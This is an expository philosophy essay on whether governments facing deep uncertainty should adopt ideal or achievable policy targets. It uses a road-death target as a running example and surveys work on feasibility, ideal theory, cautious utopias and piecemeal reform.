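# Ideal or achievable policy targets under deep uncertainty

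## Policy targets, feasibility and deep uncertainty

A policy target is a state of affairs that policymakers set out to bring about, or at least to approach. Suppose 900 people die on a country's roads each year. The government could adopt a target of no road deaths, much as Sweden did in 1997 under the name Vision Zero, or a target of cutting yearly deaths by a third, to 600, within ten years. Zero deaths is an ideal target, which the government picks for its value alone, whether or not it can be reached. The one-third cut is an achievable target because the government picks it from among the states it believes it can reach.

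The choice can change what officials do this year. Those working towards 600 would look for the 300 deaths that are cheapest to prevent, perhaps by fixing a few bad junctions and increasing drink-driving checks, and could then stop. Those working towards zero must also prevent the crashes that are expensive to prevent. They might start rebuilding the rural network now, which would take forty years and do little for the ten-year figure. The rebuilding may use money that would have saved more lives at the junctions, while the junction programme may leave a network that no later government can afford to make safe.

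The government cannot compare the two programmes directly because it does not know how traffic, vehicles and drivers will change over those forty years, and its advisers will not agree on the odds. People disagree about whether this kind of uncertainty is a reason to aim for the ideal or to keep to what looks achievable.

### Deep uncertainty

Ordinary risk analysis starts from known probabilities. An insurer who covers a million drivers cannot predict which of them will crash next year, but can predict roughly how many, because next year's drivers and roads will resemble last year's. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk from uncertainty, his word for unknowns that numerical probabilities describe poorly.

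"Deep uncertainty" is a later and wider term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institution RAND, took the phrase from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the position of climate policymakers. The definition is their own. A decision is deeply uncertain, on their account, if at least one of three things is unknown to the analysts or in dispute among the people deciding:

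- the model, meaning how the variables in the system act on one another;
- the probabilities to attach to the important variables and parameters;
- the value of the different outcomes.

A group of experts faces deep uncertainty if their models conflict, even if each expert feels quite sure. Disagreement about values also counts, so people who share a forecast can still face deep uncertainty if they cannot agree on which of the forecast outcomes would be better.

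Over forty years, the road case has all of these features. Engineers may disagree about whether a wider, straighter road prevents crashes or encourages faster driving. There are no past frequencies from which to estimate how soon most people will stop driving themselves. People also do not agree on how much slower travel should become to save one life. These questions hardly matter for next year's death count, so a single policy can face something close to plain risk in the near term and deep uncertainty in the long term.

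Standard decision analysis computes the best policy from a single model and a single set of probabilities. Lempert and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. The participants may never agree on the assumptions, which leads to gridlock, or they may settle on a best guess and get a policy tuned to it, which may fail when something outside the guess happens. Lempert and colleagues regard surprise as certain over several decades, partly because people in the future will make their own decisions. They recommend robust decision making, a computer-aided search for strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures.

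They object to policies optimised for a single forecast, which is no reason to prefer a target of zero deaths to a target of a third fewer. If anything, the objection should worry defenders of the achievable target, who also rely on a forecast when they call 600 reachable.

### Feasibility

Feasibility concerns whether agents would bring about an outcome if they tried, or how likely they would be to succeed. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) separates hard constraints, which make an outcome impossible, from soft constraints, which make success less likely. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints. For example, no government can give every citizen more than the average income. Some hard constraints are temporary. If a project costs more than a builder could raise by any means this year, it is impossible now but may be possible in ten years. Soft constraints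 are economic, institutional and cultural, and they include other people's motives. A government can push a reform through despite them, but it should expect less compliance and more resistance.

She builds two measures on this distinction. One is a yes-or-no test. An outcome O is feasible if some agent has an available action A that gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0 for at least one available action A

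The other comes in degrees:

feasibility of O = P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that gives O its best chance

Both probabilities assume that the agent performs the action, so an agent's own reluctance does not make an outcome less feasible for that agent, but other people's reluctance does. The effort an action takes does not affect feasibility either. An outcome can be perfectly feasible even if achieving it is exhausting, and winning a bet may be unlikely even though placing it is easy.

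No law of nature prevents a country from going a year without a road death, and a government could achieve this by closing the roads. Zero deaths therefore passes the yes-or-no test of feasibility, as would nearly any serious proposal, which is why Lawford-Smith thinks the test is of little use in politics. The graded measure is more useful. Suppose the best available programme has a 70 per cent chance of cutting deaths to 600 in ten years, and the best programme for reaching zero in that time has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The feasibilities are then 0.7 and 0.01. On her account, the choice also depends on how good each outcome would be and how risky the attempt is, so an outcome with low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough. Critics who call zero deaths "infeasible" usually mean that it is very unlikely, although the word suggests that it is impossible.

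Feasibility also depends on the date. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but can enrol in a class today and speak it later. Soft constraints can also weaken over time, and Lawford-Smith suggests that reformers choose early changes that weaken them. Drivers who would reject low speed limits everywhere might accept them after living with them on a few streets. But it would be too generous to count every action that agents could some day acquire as available. Ending global poverty would then be feasible, since each country could take steps now that would end it if all the others did the same. Lawford-Smith avoids this by specifying whose action is in question and treating everyone else as part of the circumstances. For a target forty years away, later governments are part of the circumstances, and their willingness to continue is a soft constraint on the government that sets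 the target.

Not everyone accepts this account. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, reviews the main rivals and finds trouble with each:

- Some philosophers call a thing feasible if people can achieve it without undue cost. But whether people can do a thing and whether it costs too much look like different questions. Closing all the roads is feasible and ruinous.
- Others ask whether the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed on trying. This gives an odd answer for a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish prevents him from even trying to save a drowning person, since he would succeed easily if he tried.
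- A further group asks what is possible with the resources now at hand. Taken as the whole story, that lets in flukes, such as winning ten lotteries in one day.

He adds that these accounts are difficult to apply to policy because they all presuppose an agent. Many political questions concern populations that never decide anything together, such as a country's drivers.

Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, proposes that we stop looking for a single correct account of feasibility, because people use feasibility judgements for several purposes: to decide which proposals deserve discussion, to allocate blame, to predict, and to compare a proposal with something that has worked elsewhere. He imagines campaigners against capital punishment who know that most voters will be moved by arguments about expense but not by arguments from human dignity. An observer may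 blame the voters for not voting on grounds of dignity, since they could do so, but the campaigners cannot make them do it and should plan accordingly. This approach seems right for the road case too. A minister choosing a target needs a prediction that accounts for whether parliament, the police and drivers will cooperate. A critic who later blames parliament for refusing the money needs to know only whether parliament could have provided it.

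People often misjudge feasibility, and Southwood lists three ways they do so: they call a thing infeasible because it is unlikely to happen, because they think it wrong, or because they have confused it with something narrower. His example of the last is someone who rejects a carbon-neutral economy as infeasible when the infeasible thing is a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices. Similarly, people can confuse "no road deaths" with "no road deaths at present speeds". These mistakes are harmful because people tend to stop discussing whatever they have judged infeasible. Carey adds that too much pessimism may lead a government to a worse outcome, and that the route there may permanently rule out better ones. Overestimating feasibility is no safer, and Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as what can happen when people pursue political ideals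 without credible assumptions about institutions and human motives.

Deep uncertainty makes these difficulties worse, because graded feasibility is a probability and the parties do not agree on the probabilities. One adviser might give zero deaths a 1 per cent chance, while another, using a different model of how vehicles will develop, gives it 20 per cent. If traffic doubled, even the target of 600 could be out of reach. Whether a target counts as achievable or ideal then depends on which model someone believes. Only the timeless hard constraints stay fixed, and they rule out very little. The advice to aim for what is feasible is therefore harder to follow in the cases where a government would most like to rely on it.

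### Three uses of an ideal

The philosophical debate about such ideals grew out of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls used "ideal theory" to mean the search for the principles of a perfectly just society, assuming that nearly everyone complies with them and that economic and cultural conditions are favourable. Non-ideal theory deals with actual injustice, where those assumptions fail. He held that ideal theory comes first, because only it provides a systematic grasp of these more pressing problems. His ideal took some account of feasibility, since it had to fit general facts about human life, such as how people respond to material incentives. Southwood warns against merging ideal theory, which concerns what a theorist may assume, with feasibility, which concerns what the resulting principles may demand.

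People use an ideal as a benchmark for judging how good other states are, as a target to bring about or approach, and as a source of rules for acting now, whatever happens later. A person can accept the first use and reject the other two, as the road case shows.

An official who accepts zero road deaths as a benchmark does not need it to tell that 600 deaths are better than 900, but it gives her a measure of what remains wrong. When the government meets its target of cutting deaths by a third, from 900 to 600, she will still regard the remaining deaths as 600 too many and will not describe the roads as safe. She can make that judgement without committing herself to any particular programme.

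She may still reject zero as a target, perhaps because she believes that the money needed to prevent the last fifty road deaths would save five hundred people in hospitals, or that such a distant goal would not help her staff decide what to do next.

She may also refuse to take her rules from the ideal of zero road deaths. A country without crashes would need no ambulances for crash victims, but a country with 900 deaths a year that scrapped its ambulances would soon have more. A more sensible rule is that no engineer may approve a road on which an ordinary driving mistake is likely to kill. She could reject this rule too, if following it meant leaving many moderately dangerous roads alone to perfect a few. Conversely, an engineer could follow the rule on moral grounds without believing that deaths will ever reach zero, or caring whether the government says they will.

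Southwood thinks people have good reason to be torn over whether an infeasible ideal can place a demand on anyone. Insisting on the infeasible looks like wishful thinking, but dropping the demand seems to let the responsible parties off too easily. One answer he sets out is that an infeasible demand cannot settle what to do but can still be a basis for criticising those who fail to meet it. On that view, voters could hold a government to account for road deaths that it had no feasible way of preventing, though they could not sensibly instruct it to prevent them all.

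Lawford-Smith holds that an outcome with zero feasibility is never worth pursuing. Carey allows that people may sometimes have a duty to pursue an impossible goal, if the pursuit itself leads to good results. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, because she is assessing the outcome and he is counting the effects of pursuing it. Those effects could still determine whether an impossible target is worth adopting. A government that aims for zero road deaths without reaching it might end with 300 a year, where the modest target would have left it at 600. It might also spend its money on the wrong roads and end with 800.

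## The argument for steering by an ideal that cannot be reached

A government that knew it would end with 300 road deaths a year by aiming for zero, and with 600 by aiming for 600, would have no trouble choosing. The harder case is a government that knows neither figure. Some philosophical work suggests that such a government should aim for zero precisely because it is so uncertain. The argument would go like this:

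1. Over several decades, nobody can reliably tell what will become feasible.
2. A government that cuts its target down to present estimates of feasibility builds the errors in those estimates into the target.
3. Some steps that look like progress now put better states out of reach later.
4. What is ideal does not depend on estimates of feasibility.
5. So the ideal is the safer guide for long-term policy.

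This argument is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom combines the four premises and draws the conclusion. Jones (2022) comes closest in *Ideal Theory as Faith*. He argues that the future is unpredictable and that progress now can rule out greater progress later, but he thinks the unpredictability defeats the case for ideals too. The point about inherited errors comes from the philosopher Patrik Baard. Anca Gheaus and David Estlund argue that justice does not depend on what is feasible or on what people are willing to do, although Estlund does not claim that an ideal of justice is a guide to how a government should act.

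### Predicting what will be feasible

Navigational ideal theory, as Jones calls it, is the attempt to describe the most just society that people could ever bring about, so that they can steer towards it. This requires knowing what will be possible, and Jones thinks nobody can know that. He relies on forecasting tournaments in which the researcher Philip Tetlock asked professors, journalists and intelligence analysts to predict things like who would win an election or whether two countries would go to war. Their accuracy fell towards that of random guessing for events five years away. Tetlock and others conclude that even the best forecasters cannot predict society a decade ahead, apart from lucky guesses and generalities, such as that some countries will be in conflict.

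Jones gives two reasons for this. The parts of a society affect one another in complicated ways, so small errors in predictions grow with time, as they do in weather forecasts. The events that change a society most, such as the invention of the printing press, are also often those people are least likely to foresee.

The tournaments tested predictions of what would happen, not of what people could achieve if they tried. An engineer who can't predict the next election may still know that the country can put up crash barriers. So the tournaments are weak evidence against a ten-year target that relies on known methods. They are stronger evidence against a forty-year target, because what a government can achieve in that time depends on future inventions and voters.

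Baard (2014) argues in *Sustainable Goals* that the common advice to set realistic goals, adjusted to the goal-setter's known abilities, may be very difficult to follow in areas such as climate adaptation. A government's abilities and values may both change before a goal falls due, and its beliefs about how they will change are uncertain too. If the goal allows only for what the government can already do, it may fail to improve performance. For great risks, Baard recommends very ambitious goals, partly because the harm is so large and so likely, and partly because nobody can say exactly where the limits of people's abilities lie.

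Suppose the government sets a forty-year target of 300 deaths because its engineers believe that no programme could do better. That target will be far too lax if carmakers then develop cars that reliably stop for pedestrians, and it may be too strict if traffic triples. Baard seems right that the engineers' mistakes carry over into the target, but this is a weak argument for an ideal target, because a later government could change the number when the new cars arrive. The original mistake does much harm only if somebody has acted on it in the meantime in a way that is hard to undo.

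### Progress that rules out something better

Philosophers who defend long-term ideals often compare reform to climbing. Jones borrows Gerald Gaus's contrast between a mountain like Fuji, which rises smoothly to one summit, and rugged ground. A climber who keeps going up will reach the top of Fuji without knowing where it is, but on rugged ground may end up on a minor peak and have to come down again. Jones cites Rawls and A. John Simmons for the same idea. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), Simmons used it to defend Rawls's view that reformers should judge a step by whether it belongs on a path to the long-term target, a test that a reform can fail even if it makes society more just this year.

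The idea is familiar from ordinary life. Jones mentions a medical student who wants to become a doctor for the poor. She would help more people this year if she left her course to volunteer full-time at a homeless shelter, but then she would never become a doctor.

To apply this to roads, suppose the junction programme cuts deaths from 900 to 600 in ten years, but encourages towns to spread out along fast roads, so that no later government can get them below 500. Rebuilding the network leaves 850 deaths after ten years and 50 after forty. An official who looks only at the ten-year figures will wrongly choose the junction programme.

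But she has no reliable way to know that, because the figures for year forty are forecasts, and the argument starts from the premise that nobody can make such forecasts reliably. If most cars drive themselves by year twenty, the country may reach 50 deaths on its old roads, and thousands of people will have died because of the rebuilding for no benefit. Knowing that zero is the best number does not help her predict which of these futures will happen. Jones accepts that knowing a goal is different from knowing how to achieve it, though he thinks the goal still provides some information. If the ideal society had no nuclear technology, for example, campaigners would at least know that a ban was worth pursuing.

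It seems, then, that progress can rule out better states, but this supports steering by the ideal only for someone who can see roughly where each path leads. Someone who cannot has a reason to avoid irreversible steps, including those towards the ideal. She might fix the junctions but forbid new building along the fast roads, which keeps the other programme possible.

### Justice without a feasibility limit

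The claim that ideals do not depend on feasibility has its clearest defence in a 2013 article by Gheaus, *The Feasibility Constraint on the Concept of Justice*. The philosopher David Wiens sets out and criticises her argument in *'Going Evaluative' To Save Justice From Feasibility* (Wiens, 2013). Gheaus says that people who use the phrase "justice requires" usually mean two things at once:

- a state of affairs must meet certain conditions in order to be just;
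- someone ought to bring such a state about.

These claims are logically independent, so the first can be true when the second is false. Gheaus imagines a natural disaster that nobody could have prevented and whose harm presumably nobody can repair. The victims are worse off through no fault of their own. In her view, if we let feasibility limit justice, we cannot explain why their situation is unjust and regrettable.

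Wiens agrees that feasibility does not limit judgements about which states are good or fair, and doubts that anyone ever thought it did. Those who believe in a feasibility limit apply it to duties. They can call the victims' situation deeply unfair and still deny that anyone has a duty to do what nobody can do. He argues that Gheaus can keep justice free of feasibility only by giving up its implications for action. In the road case, she has shown that zero deaths can be a benchmark whether or not anyone can reach it, but a government that wants a target needs a further reason to pursue zero.

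Gheaus suggests that we may have a duty to try to make it possible for other people, or for ourselves later, to bring about justice. This is close to saying that a government should steer by an ideal it cannot yet reach. She argues that the feasibility limit does not rule out such a duty, because she defines a state of affairs as feasible only if we can be reasonably confident that we could achieve it with enough will and well-directed effort. Something can therefore be infeasible now and still turn out to be possible.

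Wiens replies that she gets this result by making feasibility depend on how confident people are today. Most people who accept a feasibility limit would say that our duties depend on what we can in fact do. If we do not know whether we can reach a state, we do not know whether we have a duty to reach it, and so we are not entitled to assert that duty. He thinks the sensible response is to devote some resources to finding out. The same resources could relieve injustices that we already know how to treat, so he calls the decision about how much to devote a "difficult portfolio problem".

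Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "feasible", since both accept a duty to explore what is possible. But the difference matters for a government with a budget. Wiens's answer would support trying a rebuilt network in one region for ten years, but not committing the whole country to forty years of rebuilding. He also sets a fairly low bar for claiming a duty to reach a state. We need a reasonable expectation that the state is not likely to be infeasible, which is less than showing that it is likely to be feasible, so a target with even odds of being feasible could pass.

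### Lowering the standard to fit expected behaviour

Many limits on road safety come from what drivers are willing to do. They could all drive at 30 kilometres an hour in towns, but many will not. Estlund has argued for much of his career that such unwillingness does not lower the standard. In *Reply to Wiens* (Estlund, 2015), he distinguishes being unable to do something from being unable to bring oneself to do it. He proposes that a person is able to do something if and only if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. On this account, a lazy man is able to take his rubbish to the kerb even if we can predict that he will always stop halfway.

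Wiens had suggested a different test, under which people can do something only if repeated good-faith attempts would tend to succeed. Estlund answers with an investor, Janna, who correctly believes that she must keep her money out of apartheid South Africa. She holds out for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars, then gives in, and later does the same again. Under the good-faith test, she was unable to keep her money out and so had no duty to, which Estlund finds implausible. He also points out that if people sincerely tried and failed to resist cruel motives, the test would imply that justice no longer forbade cruelty.

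*Replies to critics* (Estlund, 2020) makes a similar argument about institutions. It describes a country that has the institutions it should have, given widespread racism that nobody can change. If justice required only the right response to how others will behave, those institutions would be just. But most people would say the country is making the best of an injustice. This seems a good reason to keep an ideal as a benchmark. If 200 of the 600 remaining road deaths happen because drivers refuse to slow down, their refusal does not make those deaths acceptable.

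Estlund does not say that governments should act as if everyone will comply. People might have a duty to both build certain institutions and comply with them, but no duty to build them when nobody will comply. He compares this to saving for retirement. Someone should have saved steadily from the start. If she did not, she should perhaps save more now than the original plan required, but that plan does not tell her how much. He regards this as a limitation of ideal principles but not a defect. The limitation is quite large for anyone who wants to use the ideal to guide policy, because a government always takes over after other people have failed to do their part.

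### Whether the ideal is any better known

Jones's main objection is that uncertainty about the future also makes it uncertain what is ideal. He argues that people who defend an ideal for a future society must show that its principles would still be right when that society arrives, which would require reliable predictions about the science, technology, economics and politics of the time. Nobody can make those predictions, so in his view no defence of such an ideal is plausible.

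Jones supports this with cases in which new knowledge changed what people thought justice involved. A right to healthcare made little sense when doctors could heal very little. The printing press helped bring about the idea of a free press. Descartes thought of animals as machines, but later research on their pain, emotions and problem-solving has led people to give them more moral weight. An ideal written before any of these discoveries would have been incomplete. Jones concludes that people may hold an ideal on faith and draw hope from it, because the same uncertainty means nobody can rule it out, but they cannot expect a whole society to adopt it as a shared goal.

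Estlund offers a possible answer in his book, *Utopophobia*, and summarises it in *Replies to critics*. Even if nobody can know which institutions would be ideal, people may know the principles those institutions should satisfy. He takes principles of justice to be moral principles, many of which we know well enough, so he expects them to be about as knowable as the rest. He does not claim this is decisive. Jones could reply that we usually find the mistakes in our principles only when we meet cases we had not imagined.

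Whether uncertainty about feasibility brings equal uncertainty about what is ideal depends on the ideal. Jones's navigational ideal is the best of the states that will be possible, so any doubt about what will be possible is also a doubt about the ideal. That part of his objection does not apply to an ideal chosen for its value alone. His point about changing moral views does, but it affects some ideals much more than others. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would make us glad of road deaths, and Jones himself allows that we can name some things an ideal society would not contain, such as slavery. A complete ideal of transport, however, is deeply uncertain, because it would have to settle how fast people may travel, who may drive and how closely the state may watch each journey, and people already disagree about all of these.

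A narrow ideal such as zero deaths is therefore more certain than most forecasts of what will be feasible, and to that extent the argument holds. But it is more certain partly because it leaves out the difficult questions. If a government could eliminate the last fifty deaths only by recording every journey, it could not use the ideal of zero deaths to decide whether the result was worth the surveillance.

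### Is the ideal a safer guide?

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an ideal can be free of errors about feasibility and still be dangerous to pursue. Jones gives the example of a society in which everyone always acts justly. Each person could do their part, yet there is virtually no chance that all of them will. A government that pursues this ideal will do some good at first by improving compliance, but beyond a certain point it will resort to draconian surveillance and make things worse. A defender of the ideal would have to show that governments do less harm by following it than by following a mistaken estimate of what is feasible. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's theorem about keeping to ideal rules when information is very poor comes closest to showing this. Wiens has argued in later work that ideals make bad targets in any case.

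*Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) discusses four objections to goals that nobody can achieve, with Vision Zero as one of its examples. The objections are that such goals are too imprecise to guide action, too far-reaching to guide action, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. Edvardsson Björnberg holds that counter-arguments weaken all four, though she calls her defence of utopian goals tentative.

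- Imprecision is a separate fault from being out of reach. "Safe roads" is vague, but zero deaths is an exact number, and officials can settle the unclear cases by deciding, for example, whether to count a driver who dies of his injuries a month later.
- It is true that a goal as distant as zero does not tell an engineer which junction to repair first. The usual answer is to set nearer goals on the way, such as 600 deaths in ten years. This works, but somebody then has to estimate what is feasible in ten years, so the government ends up relying on the estimates that the ideal was meant to replace.
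- A goal might be counterproductive because staff give up once they realise that they will never reach it. They may not, if they can get closer to it and each death they prevent counts as a success. This is a question about how people behave, and philosophers cannot settle it by argument.
- The moral complaint may be that the government is promising something it cannot deliver, or blaming officials for failing at the impossible. It can meet both by saying openly that it does not expect to reach zero. That is no help against the complaint that the money would have saved more people in hospitals.

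The argument that an unreachable ideal is worth pursuing because we can get closer to it holds only for some ideals. A country with 50 road deaths a year has nearly all the benefit of a country with none. But people can't cross a river on three-quarters of a bridge, so a government that could never finish the bridge would do better to buy a ferry.

### Cautious utopias

*Cautious utopias* (Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg, 2015) later proposed a compromise, a kind of long-term goal for policies such as sustainable development. The people who set a cautious utopia believe, without being certain, that they can achieve it and that it will remain desirable. They also accept that they may have to adjust it as their wishes or the facts change. Under this definition, a government cannot adopt zero deaths as a cautious utopia if it is sure it can never reach zero, or if it would refuse to reconsider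 the goal whatever happened. The paper also suggests quality criteria for such goals. In his thesis, Baard (2016) places them between realistic and utopian goals according to how much uncertainty they allow, and says that they too can improve performance.

A goal that changes every year is of little use, because people rely on it to plan ahead and coordinate. In *Setting and Revising Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2016) asks when there is enough reason to reconsider one. A government has some reason to do so if it changes its mind about whether the goal is achievable or worth achieving, but whether that reason is sufficient also depends on pragmatic, moral and symbolic factors. In the road case, the government might have half-finished contracts, or residents who gave up their land on the understanding that the work would continue. Dropping the target might also seem to signal that some deaths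 no longer matter.

Some of the changes can be made to interim goals instead of the final one. *Setting and Revising Goals* describes a government that wants to cut emissions by at least 70 per cent by 2050 and treats its targets for 2025 and 2035 as steps towards that. Baard considers how people might come to doubt a goal after a surprising event, or when respectable critics disagree about the means or the values behind it. He suggests asking whether the doubt is valid and exactly what it is about. If speed cameras turn out not to reduce deaths, the government should stop buying them, but the finding is very little evidence about whether to aim for zero deaths.

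Edvardsson Björnberg notes that how much evidence a government needs before it believes it can achieve a goal could depend partly on what is at stake in setting the goal or not setting it, though this departs from the strict rule that people should base their beliefs only on evidence. This approach would favour ambitious goals where failure to act would be terrible. I would be wary of it, since a government that accepts weaker evidence whenever the stakes are high could persuade itself that almost anything was achievable.

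Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg's case for cautious utopias keeps much of the original argument. They agree that nobody knows what will become feasible and that present abilities are too tight a limit for a long-term goal. But they require the people who set the goal to believe it is achievable. Those people therefore still need some estimate of feasibility, and the ideal loses the independence from such estimates that was supposed to make it safer. The remaining argument supports aiming higher than present abilities would justify and being ready to change the goal, but it gives no reason to prefer an unreachable target to a merely ambitious one.

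Advisers who disagree about the chance of reaching zero deaths may also disagree about whether zero qualifies as a cautious utopia. They might still all accept a target of fewer than 100 deaths, with a review in ten years.

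## The arguments for achievable targets and local improvement

Uncertainty about the distant future has also led people to conclude the opposite, that a government should set ideals aside and improve what it can see. Such a government would repair the junctions engineers already know are dangerous, count the deaths for a few years, and then decide what to do next. This advice is older than the debate over Rawls, and its defenders give different reasons for it.

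### Reform in small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument for local improvement in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, in which a government rebuilds society to a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, in which it looks for the worst present evils and tries to remove them. He preferred the piecemeal approach mainly because it lets people learn from their mistakes. If a government changes one speed limit and deaths rise, it has a fair idea of what to undo. If it changes the speed limits, road layouts and driving test in the same year and deaths rise, it will struggle to tell which change caused the rise. Popper also thought that people agree more easily about present evils than about an ideal society, and that their ideals may change during the decades it takes to build one.

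The political scientist Charles Lindblom took a similar view of everyday administration in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. In the textbook method, an official ranks all the relevant values, lists every possible policy and calculates which one serves the values best. Lindblom argued that nobody has the time or information to do this for a complicated question, and that officials mostly compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. They often discover what they value by comparing them. An official may not know how many minutes of travel a life is worth, but still be able to choose between limits of 40 and 50 kilometres an hour on a particular road.

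Lindblom judged a policy by whether people with different aims could agree on it. In his example, American liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it because they wanted unions to demand fewer private pensions. This test has an advantage under deep uncertainty because people who disagree about the value of outcomes can still agree on a policy. But comparing slightly different policies is most useful when next year's problems resemble this year's. An official who compared minor changes to horse traffic rules in 1900 would have learned little about how to manage cars.

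*Against Ideal Guidance* (Wiens, 2014) discusses a more purely logical argument made by the economist Amartya Sen in 2009. People can work out that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Likewise, they can judge that one policy is more just than another without a picture of perfect justice. Sen adds that such a picture would not be enough to compare policies anyway, because real societies fall short of it in many ways and it does not determine how to weigh one shortfall against another. Suppose one country has 600 road deaths and no cameras, and another has 400 deaths and a camera on every corner. Someone who knows that the ideal country has neither deaths nor cameras still does not know which of the two is better.

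Simmons replies that people who want to reach the highest peak, and not just a higher one, need to know where it is. Wiens makes a different objection, comparing an ideal to a guidebook. A traveller can enjoy Argentina without a guidebook, and having one does not guarantee a good holiday, but it may still be useful. He therefore thinks critics of ideals have to show that an ideal is misleading or uninformative, and he has tried to do so himself.

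### The feasibility frontier

Economists use a production possibility frontier to mark the limit of what a country can produce from its labour, capital and raw materials. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, extends the idea from goods to states of society. He counts as a resource anything people need in order to change things, including technology, institutional capacity and motivation. The model has four steps:

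1. Start with every possible world, meaning every complete way that history might go.
2. Describe each world at each moment by four facts: its stock of resources, the ways people can convert or invest them, the causal processes by which resources produce social outcomes, and the outcomes themselves.
3. Keep only the worlds that match the actual world on all four facts today. These are the possible futures of our own world.
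4. Count a state of affairs as feasible only if it occurs in at least one of those futures.

A government may have to spend resources twice, first to get the resources it lacks and then to produce the outcome. For example, it might spend money training engineers this decade so that they can rebuild roads in the next. It must also meet all the requirements at once. Wiens imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A government might be able to obtain any one of these but not all of them, because whatever it spends on one is no longer available for the others.

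This condition is stricter than Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test, which excludes only what logic and the laws of nature exclude. For Wiens, a lack of money or motivation can make a state infeasible outright, even if the missing motivation is the agent's own. But he also counts a state as feasible if people could reach it by first changing their circumstances, even through a long series of steps. He therefore rejects Gheaus's idea of a duty to make infeasible things feasible.

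He then compares the ideal world, which ranks highest of all possible worlds, with the best feasible world, which ranks highest among our possible futures. If the ideal world is one of our possible futures, the two are the same, but we could learn that only by studying what is feasible. Otherwise, the ideal world started from different conditions, and we would need a reason to believe that its history and ours lead to the same or nearly the same place. He thinks nobody has such a reason without examining both histories.

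A made-up example shows how the state most like the ideal can be a bad choice. Suppose the people of a town value slow driving (S) and open streets without barriers between walkers and cars (O), and score each out of 10. Open streets are dangerous when drivers go fast, so the overall value V includes a penalty for combining the two:

V = S + O − (10 − S) × O / 2

| State | Slow driving | Open streets | Penalty | Overall value |
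|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Today | 4 | 3 | 9 | −2 |
| Slower driving, barriers removed | 6 | 10 | 20 | −4 |
| Slower driving, more barriers | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the town cannot raise slow driving above 6 and has to choose between the last two programmes, removing the barriers brings it closer to the ideal, because both programmes slow drivers equally and only this one fully opens the streets. But removing them is also worse than doing nothing. Each extra point of openness adds 1 to the value but also subtracts (10 − S)/2, so opening the streets raises the value only when slow driving (S) is above 8. If drivers ever became that careful, the town should take its barriers down again.

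If closeness to the ideal were measured by overall value, comparing programmes with the ideal would not help the town choose between them. The programme with more barriers would count as closer, because its value is nearer to 20, but the town would have to work out the value of each programme before it could tell.

Wiens makes the same point about ideal rules. A rule of strict material equality would do little harm among people who work hard without extra pay, but it would reduce production and leave people worse off if they need the incentive. He also appeals to the economic theory of the second best, though *Assessing ideal theories* argues that this theory does not refute ideal targets in general.

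He also concludes that nobody can locate the frontier far ahead. To find out whether zero road deaths is feasible in forty years, a government would have to trace how money, technology and motives will affect one another, and how early choices will limit later ones. He thinks this may be manageable for limited reforms over the short to medium term, but is beyond human ability for far-reaching changes in the long term. If he is right, the same limit applies to anyone who sets an achievable target for year forty.

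Wiens recommends that political philosophers study failures instead, by which he means states morally worse than known feasible alternatives. Philosophers would find the cause of a failure, compare the remedies, and recommend one that seems likely to leave room for further progress. He accepts that reformers who work this way may get stuck at a state that is better than anything nearby but far from the best. He replies that people who follow an ideal cannot foresee the path ahead either.

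This reply is only partly convincing, because he counts a problem as a failure only if it has a known remedy. A ministry that addressed only such problems might never ask why people have to drive so much. *Nonideal Theory as Ideology* makes the related political objection that ruling out utopian theorising from the start risks entrenching an unjust status quo.

### Wiens, Erman and Möller

In *Against Ideal Guidance* (*Journal of Politics*, 2015), Wiens claimed that ideals are "utterly uninformative" about which principles people should aim to satisfy in an unjust world. The political scientist Eva Erman and the philosopher Niklas Möller published a critique in 2022, which they summarise on the journal's blog. They think he shows only the trivial truth that people who already know the principles of the best feasible world have no use for ideal ones. Erman and Möller say people could also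 begin with ideal principles and ask whether a world that follows them is feasible. They consider this the usual way to proceed, because people cannot recognise the best feasible world without some political theory to judge it by.

Erman and Möller also extend Sen's comparison with mountains. Travellers who are far away can simply head for northern India. Once they reach New Delhi, they have to choose, because Everest and K2 lie in different directions and a wrong turn could close the route to Everest. They give the example of an irreversible decision about nuclear power. This is a good answer to Sen, who leaves out the effect of one choice on later ones. It is less effective against Wiens, who doubts that anyone knows which of the mountains they can reach is highest.

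Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, accepts that the criticisms are "largely correct" and rebuilds the argument. He first separates the standard people use to rank societies from the principles that the ideal society follows. Someone who asks why she should accept Rawls's principles gets no reason from being told that a society governed by those principles satisfies them best. She needs to hear that such a society does best by some other standard, such as how free or well off its members are. So people must have a standard before they can choose an ideal, and they can apply that standard directly to the societies they can reach.

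Theorists usually choose their ideal society by comparing societies under favourable assumptions, for example that citizens want to obey just rules. Even if the principles of the ideal society are feasible in the actual world, they may not be those of the best feasible society, because the theorists never compared it with societies that fail to meet their assumptions. The only way to check is to find the best feasible society, and anyone who has found it no longer needs the ideal. If the ideal principles are infeasible, a defender of the ideal might propose the most similar feasible principles, but would have to check those in the same way.

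Wiens argues that if nobody can find the best feasible society, then nobody can show that an ideal is the right long-term objective.

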